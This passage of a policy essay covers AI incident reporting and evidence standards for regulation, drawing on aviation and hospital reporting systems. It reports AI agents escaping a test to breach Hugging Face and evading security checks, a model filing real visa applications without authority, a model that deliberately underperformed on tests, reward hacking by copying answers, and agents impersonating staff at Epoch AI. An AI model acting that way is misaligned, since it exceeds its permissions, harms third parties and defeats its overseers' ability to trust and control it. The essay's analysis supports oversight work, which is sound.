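Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat began threatening some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published an account of the cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily check whether a model insults a group of people, but they need subtler tests to show that it associates the group with worse jobs. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the seventeen authors who called for a high standard of proof had undisclosed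 ties to industry.

Spending more on developing a technology than on studying its dangers is common outside AI. The European Environment Agency reports that the European Union spent about €28.5 billion over two decades on research into nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, and that only about 3% of it went to studying possible hazards. No percentage is obviously correct, but any comparison of the evidence of benefits with the evidence of harm should take into account how little was spent looking for harm.

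Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they use *Challenger* as an example of a disaster that followed good empirical results. The shuttle had flown nine successful missions, but its engineers also had records of damaged seals from across the fleet, and more attention to the evidence might have saved the crew.

Their main proposal depends on separating two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* rules limit what developers can do with their systems, much as a ban on an ingredient limits what manufacturers can put in food. *Process* rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring documentation, much as food companies have to print nutritional information. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these would produce the missing evidence.

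The decision rule supports measures that gather evidence, if the evidence arrives in time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the hazard is real in the earlier example, where a measure costs 10 and averts a loss of 40. Acting at once would lose 6 on average, because the measure would cost 10 and avert an average loss of 4. Suppose also that a reporting rule costing 0.5 would reveal within a year whether the hazard is real, and that after this delay the measure would avert only 35. There is a 10% chance that officials would discover a real hazard and gain 25 by acting (35 − 10). The reporting rule would therefore gain 2.5 on average for a cost of 0.5.

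| Probability that the hazard is real | Best choice in this example |
|---|---|
| **Below 2%** | Do nothing |
| **2% to about 63%** | Require reports, then act if the hazard is real |
| **Above about 63%** | Act at once |

On these figures, both sides are partly right. Reporting is worthwhile on very weak evidence, as Casper and colleagues say. Being able to find out first also raises the standard for immediate restrictions from 25% to about 63%, which is close to what Bommasani and colleagues wanted. But the example assumes that a year's delay does little damage. If the measure would avert only 10 after a year, officials would gain nothing by acting then, and the reports would be useless. They might also be useless if companies left out the important facts or nobody in government read them.

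Casper and colleagues list fifteen measures for producing evidence. These include requiring developers to register their most powerful systems, assess the risks, let independent experts do the same, monitor what happens after release, and report serious incidents. By the researchers' count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen and partly adopted five. Britain, Canada and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI.

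Requiring companies to document risks is partly meant to remove a reason for staying ignorant of them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later help someone sue them. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a case about a fire in a Ford Pinto, the company's own crash-test records helped the victim win. A cautious lawyer might conclude that engineers should write less down. But if every developer has to record its risk assessments, and courts can compare them, a company with nothing on file looks careless.

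The obvious objection is that these requirements burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that a mistaken registration requirement only creates some unnecessary paperwork, and that large AI companies have already promised to do several of the other things on the list. That is a good answer for registration, but an independent risk assessment is a greater burden, especially if a company has to finish it before releasing a model, which also delays the model's benefits.

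Another objection is that reports about AI's dangers could lead to lawsuits and stricter rules. Casper and colleagues agree, but say this would happen only if the information persuaded people that stricter rules were necessary. Someone who wants policy to follow the evidence would find it hard to object to that outcome.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face what the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called an "evidence dilemma", which Bengio and colleagues made a central theme of the 2026 edition. If policymakers act on weak evidence, they may adopt rules that do nothing or cause harm, and such rules can be hard to remove. If they wait for conclusive evidence, society may be unprotected when harm comes.

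This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but evidence about AI also goes out of date. A careful study of a model may appear after the developer has replaced that model. The 2026 edition, published in February and drawing on research from before December 2025, stated that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, meaning AI that operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could still shut them down, so this was not a loss of control as the edition defined it. But a minister who had read the edition when it came out would have had little reason to expect the break-in.

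Some of the missing evidence is scientific. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models' error rate rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they gave unsafe medical advice and supported false beliefs more often, but they did about as well as before on standard tests. Models have also become more likely to recognise when someone is testing them, and in some experiments they deliberately performed worse. Governments can fund research into better tests, but they can't guarantee that scientists will find them.

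Other evidence already exists, but companies keep it to themselves. Developers know what data they used, what went wrong during training and how their models did in internal tests. They may have good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting a model from thieves. But where the information exists, officials can ask for it or require it by law, rather than act blindly or wait for science.

A possible compromise is to agree on the response before the evidence arrives. An article in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, gives the example of a model that can provide dangerous advice to terrorists. The developer would have to protect the model from theft, and could release it only after showing that even a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice. These rules would apply only once somebody had demonstrated the capability. This lets people who disagree about whether AI will become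 dangerous agree on what to do if it does. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a similar plan in 2024. But such a rule works only if someone runs the right test and reports the result honestly. The rule would also fail if the model deliberately did badly on the test.

### What the two sides still dispute

Almost everyone in this argument supports more transparency and some form of incident reporting. In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues called for early warning systems, more openness from developers and a way to report harm after a model's release. Narayanan and Kapoor's measures for resilience include transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law than the one he had vetoed. The new law requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who give warnings.

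| | Transparency and incident reporting | Limits on building or releasing models |
|---|---|---|
| **Bommasani and colleagues (2024)** | In favour, with more research on who should have to disclose what | Only on strong evidence |
| **Narayanan and Kapoor** | In favour, as part of resilience | Generally opposed to drastic limits |
| **Casper and colleagues** | Should be compulsory now | Weak evidence may justify waiting |

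They still disagree about when to make these measures compulsory, and for whom. Bommasani and colleagues objected in 2024 that the computing thresholds in American and European rules had no solid evidence behind them, and wanted more rigorous studies first. Casper and colleagues agree that computing power is a poor guide to danger, but would use it until governments can assess models directly. Casper and colleagues have the better argument when a rule requires only registration and basic reports, because a misplaced threshold would do little damage there, though it would do much more in a ban.

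Researchers also disagree about whether a prediction counts as evidence. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor call it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from AGI, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against. That is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. In their 2025 report for Newsom, Bommasani and colleagues accepted modelling, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harm. The history of CFCs supports them, since Molina and Rowland had only a theory and some laboratory chemistry when they gave their warning in 1974.

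The deepest disagreement is about speed. Resilience and reporting both take time, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect there will be enough because they think people and companies will adopt advanced AI slowly. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that forecasts AI development, rejects this and predicts a sudden jump in capabilities within two to ten years. If the group is right, taking a year to collect reports could do far more harm than it does in the worked example, and governments would have to act on weaker evidence.

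The Hugging Face breach does not clearly support either side. It did serious harm within days, but the people involved contained it without extraordinary powers. It does support one part of Casper and colleagues' proposal, the requirement that developers register powerful models even if they don't intend to release them, because such a model did most of the hacking.

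## Reporting systems that turn signals into action

Almost everyone in the argument over proof wants AI companies to report incidents, but a report can only prevent harm if it reaches somebody who can use it. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood their landing clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody told the other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

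### How pilots report their mistakes

America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 by inviting pilots to report their errors. Many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. The next year the FAA handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which employs aviation experts but can't punish pilots. The FAA still pays for the programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

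Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all file reports. At least two analysts, mostly experienced pilots and controllers, read each report and may phone the reporter with questions. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing, and remove other identifying details from the report. If the danger looks urgent, NASA alerts whoever can deal with it, such as the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. It also publishes a monthly newsletter and a database that anyone can search.

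Reporters get limited immunity in return. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it can still record a violation. But it waives the fine or suspension if the person reported within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and has had no violation in the past five years. This gives pilots a strong reason to report inadvertent mistakes, such as misreading an instruction, but not offenses such as flying drunk.

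Pilots clearly trust NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports and now gets around 100,000 a year. It is much harder to show that the reports prevent accidents. Fatal airline crashes have become far rarer since the system began in 1976, but engines, cockpit warnings and training also improved over the same period.

The best statistical evidence is about near misses in general. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who also worked on the near-miss experiments, studied the records of American airlines from 1990 to 2007. They reported that airlines became safer after near misses that looked obviously dangerous, but not after those without clear signs of danger. Outside analysts may therefore be most useful for reports of near misses that don't look dangerous,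 because airlines are unlikely to learn from those on their own.

Hospitals copied aviation's reporting systems with less success. In a 2007 study of 1,006 admissions to an English hospital, a review of patients' notes found 110 in which a safety incident had caused harm. Staff had reported only six. By the late 2010s England's national system was collecting about two million reports a year, but Carl Macrae, who studies safety in both industries, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health services had focused on collecting reports and neglected to investigate them.

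Aviation authorities can also collect warnings without acting on them. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Using data the government already held, investigators then counted 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come within about a nautical mile of each other there while less than 400 feet apart in altitude.

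### What a copy for AI would lack

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incidents, which would be the nearest equivalent to NASA's system. NIST, the American standards agency, is an obvious host because it has technical staff and isn't a regulator.

The immunity would be harder to copy. Pilots report partly because the FAA could take away their licences and promises not to. AI engineers have no licences to lose, and are more likely to fear that their employer will fire them or that someone will use the report to sue the company. NIST can't protect them from either without a new law.

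Removing names from reports would also protect AI company employees less than it protects airline crews. US airlines operate so many flights that an anonymous report could be about almost any crew. A report about an agent escaping from a hacking test could come from only a few companies, and perhaps from only a dozen people.

But AI developers can keep a complete log of what their agents did, an advantage aviation lacked in 1976, when ASRS reports depended heavily on what pilots remembered. Companies found many of the 2026 break-ins by searching old records, much as the hospital researchers found harm by reading patients' notes. A reporting system for AI should require such searches as well as accept reports from staff.

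### The rules in December 2026

No federal law clearly requires American companies to report when their agents break out of a test, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Several states and the European Union do have binding rules. In the table, "frontier" developers are those that train the most powerful models, which the states identify mainly by the computing power used in training.

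| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | How fast | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 73** (delayed from August 2026 to December 2027 or later) | Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | National regulators |
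| **EU AI Act, Article 55** (in force) | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The same kinds of serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office |
| **California, SB 53** (in force) | Frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority |
| **New York, RAISE Act** (from the start of 2027) | Frontier developers | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state office |
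| **US federal arrangements** (October 2026; no statute) | AI developers | Incidents involving their models, including breaches and hacks | "Immediately" | Federal officials, through a process still being designed |

Illinois will apply New York's deadline and definition from the start of 2027. OpenAI and several other companies have signed a voluntary European code of practice that gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

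The federal arrangements took shape within days in October, after Anthropic disclosed odd behaviour by its models. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's Super Intelligence Force, named after the administration's term for advanced AI, told developers to disclose incidents immediately. It then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process.

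The next day three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. These definitions would cover far more early warnings than the state laws do, but following the guidance is voluntary.

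Reporting deadlines can shorten only part of the delay, because they generally start when a company discovers an incident. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, so a 72-hour limit could have saved only a few days out of roughly two months. Such a limit would have helped more in Australia. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and waited a month before telling the government. It then emailed a general public inbox.

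### Applying the rules to the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI may not have had a legal duty to tell any government about the breach of Hugging Face. California's law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the breach against the fourth, which has several conditions:

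- The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The agents had bypassed restrictions, but in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it. METR and Redwood Research later found that they had evaded automated security checks, so this condition now looks easier to meet.
- It must have happened outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour. This was a hacking test, but OpenAI had not designed it to make agents escape and attack a real company.
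- It must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

California officials said the breach fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Their reading is defensible, but it shows that the law has its conditions in the wrong order, because officials often can't tell whether an incident reveals a catastrophic risk until they have the information a report would contain. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, 2026). In September Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*,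 2026).

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta point out that the breach doesn't clearly fit any of the harms in the AI Act's definition. The Next Web objects that the main model was never on the market, but this may not settle the matter. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and Arnold and Llerena describe only the main model as unreleased. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

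The AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and asked for more, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It sent a similar request to Anthropic. So an uncertain duty backed by a regulator with enforcement powers led to more questions than California's precise definition did. This arrangement still isn't reliable, since Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on an incident discovered later, which involved the public software library RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it.

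None of the binding rules would have covered the signals that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June, because nobody had yet been harmed. Under the October guidance, agents reaching the internet without permission would probably have counted as a control incident. A report to Washington in June could have prevented the breach only if an official had understood it within a few weeks. Reporting might have helped more inside OpenAI, where the staff who handled the June alert could have found a written report of what another team had seen in May.

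### GovAI's seven recommendations

The research organisation GovAI published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief on how to fix these rules, in September 2026. The table matches each of its recommendations with the cause of discounting that it would address.

| Recommendation | Cause of discounting | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Report near misses** | People take comfort from lucky escapes | Someone has to recognise the near miss |
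| **Include training, testing and internal use** | Outsiders can't look where the danger first appears | Reports may reveal secret products |
| **Investigate serious events independently** | Companies judge their own conduct | Investigators need expertise and access |
| **Make it easier to tell whose agent did something** | Victims can't connect separate signals | People can run open models anonymously |
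| **Specify which data developers must keep** | Evidence disappears before anyone understands it | Logs contain private information |
| **Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports** | Fear of liability keeps people quiet | Careless companies may also benefit |
| **Require plans to fix failures, check them and share lessons** | Organisations forget, and rivals never hear | Regulators have to follow up for years |

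Extending incident reporting to tests and internal use would fill its largest gap. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have treated AI as a security-critical industry, like aviation and nuclear power, but it required reports only of incidents that occurred after a system was deployed. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test. Developers are also likely to use their most capable models internally before selling them, often with fewer safeguards.

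Near misses should come next, but a legal duty to report all of them could require endless reports or have no effect. "Foreseeable risk" is a matter of judgement, and a company that doesn't want to report can decide that there was none. A short list of observable events, such as an agent reaching a network that its operator had closed to it, would be easier to enforce. Staff could report anything else voluntarily. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries, also discusses combining mandatory thresholds with voluntary channels.

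After a serious event, independent investigation is probably the most valuable of the seven. An official investigator could have questioned OpenAI's on-call staff, whose decisions were outside METR's scope. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency to run such investigations. The investigating body should not also receive confidential reports, because staff will be slower to confide in an office they expect to investigate them. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, while NASA collects confidential reports.

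Better attribution is easier to justify. When Hugging Face announced in July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, the public did not know whose agent it was until OpenAI said publicly five days later that its own models were responsible. If several small companies suffered such attacks and none could identify the source, nobody would notice that one faulty model had caused them all.

### Reporting beyond frontier models

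All these proposals focus on a few large developers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York's law will miss much of the danger if it does the same. They think the Hugging Face breach was less worrying than a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers, who showed that AI models anyone can download and run locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

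Matias and Zhang want New York to judge a system's risk by the computing power used in training and also by how independently the system acts, what tools it can use and where people use it. Their proposal addresses the kind of fixed idea about danger that Turner found at the Coal Board. A modest model with access to a bank's payment system may be more dangerous than a powerful model used to write poems.

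They also want reports from every stage between the developer and the user. The developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with it after downloading it. The companies that deploy these models have that information, but nobody requires them to pass it on. NIST has accepted that responsibilities need clarifying, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists coordination between developers, deployers and users as an area for future work.

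Matias and Zhang also warn about false reassurance. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for a successful result and can encourage it to mislead testers. The Next Web describes an OpenAI agent that had to recreate a program. It exploited a security hole to read the original, copied the answer and got the reward. Matias and Zhang say scientists have no reliable way to prevent such deception, so a clean test result or a model's own account of an incident may be weaker evidence than it appears.

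They propose common standards for incident reports and follow-up analysis, because signals are hard to combine when people describe them differently. Finally, they want New York to reduce the burden of reporting and set strong rules on conflicts of interest, since the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. This addresses the problem that those who know about a danger often have the most to lose by mentioning it.

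A recent incident supports their case for including smaller organisations. In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests AI, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. According to Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, the agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group. They tried to trick its database into running their commands and impersonated its staff. Both organisations published accounts, although no regulator required them to.

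It is hard to decide which mistakes businesses should have to report. If every business that uses an AI agent had to report every mistake, New York's new office would mostly receive reports of minor errors, such as wrongly booked meetings. Requiring reports only when an agent breaks into other people's systems, moves money without permission or does something similarly serious would cover Trajectory's incident and exclude most other mistakes.

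### Protecting people who warn

A reporting rule depends on employees telling their own company what they have seen, and some will need protection. In *Protecting early warners and late victims*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, Carl Cranor, a philosopher who writes about toxic substances and the law, discusses scientists who were harassed for giving warnings and victims who struggled to get compensation. One of his proposals is to extend whistleblower protections to scientists who give early warnings.

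The extension matters because a law that only stopped companies from dismissing their own employees would not have helped Herbert Needleman, whose accusers were not his employers. It also would not help an academic or an outside tester who finds a dangerous fault in an AI model.

Late amendments to California's SB 53 narrowed its whistleblower protections, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The special protection applies to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also reasonably believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who notices agents leaving one another messages might fail both tests, because safety isn't the engineer's job and the messages don't look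 catastrophic.

The law also protects employees only when they report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't mention outside evaluators such as METR. Whoever is right in Tomek Korbak's dispute with OpenAI over his contact with METR, staff who help with an outside investigation should know in advance what they may say. A company could tell them in writing.

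Other laws fill some of the gaps. California protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the government. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have covered reports of AI Act violations, including those made by contractors. But an employee can see something dangerous that isn't illegal, as OpenAI's staff did in May. The most useful change would be to protect any employee or contractor working on a model who reports a danger in good faith, even if they turn out to be wrong.

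SB 53 includes one good idea for getting warnings answered. Large developers must give covered staff an anonymous internal channel, send anyone who uses it monthly updates, and tell senior managers about reports every quarter. Roger Boisjoly's warning about the space shuttle's seals reached a vice-president but got too little follow-up. Having to give regular updates makes such neglect more awkward.

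### Triggers fixed in advance

A trigger fixed in advance stops work automatically when a particular signal appears, unless a named person explains in writing why it is safe to continue. This follows Katja Grace's advice to write rules before they are needed. It also reverses the burden of proof from before the *Challenger* launch, when Thiokol's engineers had to show that launching was unsafe.

For an AI company, it could work like this:

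1. The company lists signals that its staff can observe, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed test or using a channel that nobody approved.
2. When monitoring software detects one, it pauses the test without waiting for anybody's decision.
3. A named manager who wants to restart the test writes down what happened, why continuing is safe and what evidence would change that judgement.
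4. Someone who has no stake in the release date reads the explanation and checks it against earlier ones.
5. The permission expires after a week, so continuing requires a new explanation.

The June alert at OpenAI would have set off such a trigger once staff found the message board. They might still have talked themselves into continuing, but anyone checking for earlier cases would have had a good chance of learning about the agents another team had seen in May.

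The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA contains parts of this plan. It tells companies to set out responses to defined scenarios, enforce them automatically where they can, and agree on how to score an incident's severity. A separate practice covers verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work.

Rules that require people to act on a warning sign often fail when nobody has to justify breaking them. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing and try again if the aircraft isn't at the right speed and on the right path by a certain height. The Flight Safety Foundation, which studies aviation accidents, found that crews abandoned the landing in only about 3% of these cases. Nearly all the others landed safely, which made it easier to continue the next time.

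Written justifications can also become routine, as Lawrence Mulloy's paperwork did before *Challenger*, which is why the outside reader and the expiry date matter. Each exception should make the next one harder to get, and the outside reader should see all of them together so that people can't keep reusing the same explanation.

A list of triggers can include only signals that people have imagined. In conditions that the European Environment Agency calls ignorance, the next dangerous signal won't be on the list. A partial remedy is to add a general trigger for anything staff can't explain within a fixed time, similar to OpenAI's new 30-minute rule. Staff can use this trigger without predicting what the danger will look like, as long as they admit that they don't understand what they are seeing.

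### Objections and replies

Critics of wider reporting fear that regulators will receive more reports than they can handle. According to Parekh (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are already examining tens of thousands of episodes in which agents did things nobody had asked for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* that reporting can be too broad for anyone to act on, but also says it can be too narrow for proper oversight.

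Roughly ten people could give 50,000 reports a first reading in a year, with two analysts each spending ten minutes on every report (about 16,700 hours in total). Full transcripts would take far longer, so regulators would need to read only the most serious ones closely and use software and statistical methods, such as those drug regulators use, on the rest. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, says that how to sort the reports is one of the main decisions California has to make at the start. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies send a simple notice at first and combine less urgent events in periodic reports.

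Alarm fatigue is a more serious problem inside companies, where staff who get too many alerts can learn to dismiss them all. Hospitals have faced this for years, because most alarms from patients' monitors don't require any action. On one heart ward at Boston Medical Center, nurses silenced the minor alarms and required an immediate response to the rest. The number of audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to 10,000, and the hospital reported no harm from missed alarms. An AI company could similarly keep its list of triggers short and remove any that had stopped many tests without revealing a problem.

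Liability may discourage companies from being candid. Hoefer points out that a frank report of what failed and what engineers knew could be as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests legal protection for companies that take part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that companies pay a deposit before joining, which they would get back in stages if they took part in good faith.

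Legal protection should not leave victims unable to prove what happened to them. A law could bar the use of a report as evidence while leaving the underlying logs and emails available to a court. Companies could then write frank reports without having them used against them in court, but could not hide a document by attaching it to a report. As in aviation, protection should exclude crimes and deliberate violations, and should apply only if the company reports quickly.

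Small firms have fewer staff and lawyers to prepare reports, so reporting duties could increase with company size. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a federal bill called FRONTIER, under which any developer training a model above a computing threshold would report incidents, but only larger developers would need annual audits. Small firms that only deploy other companies' models could have a lighter duty, such as sending a one-page notice after a serious event. Trajectory Labs gave a much fuller account without any law requiring it, and admitted that oversight had lapsed when a manager went on medical leave.
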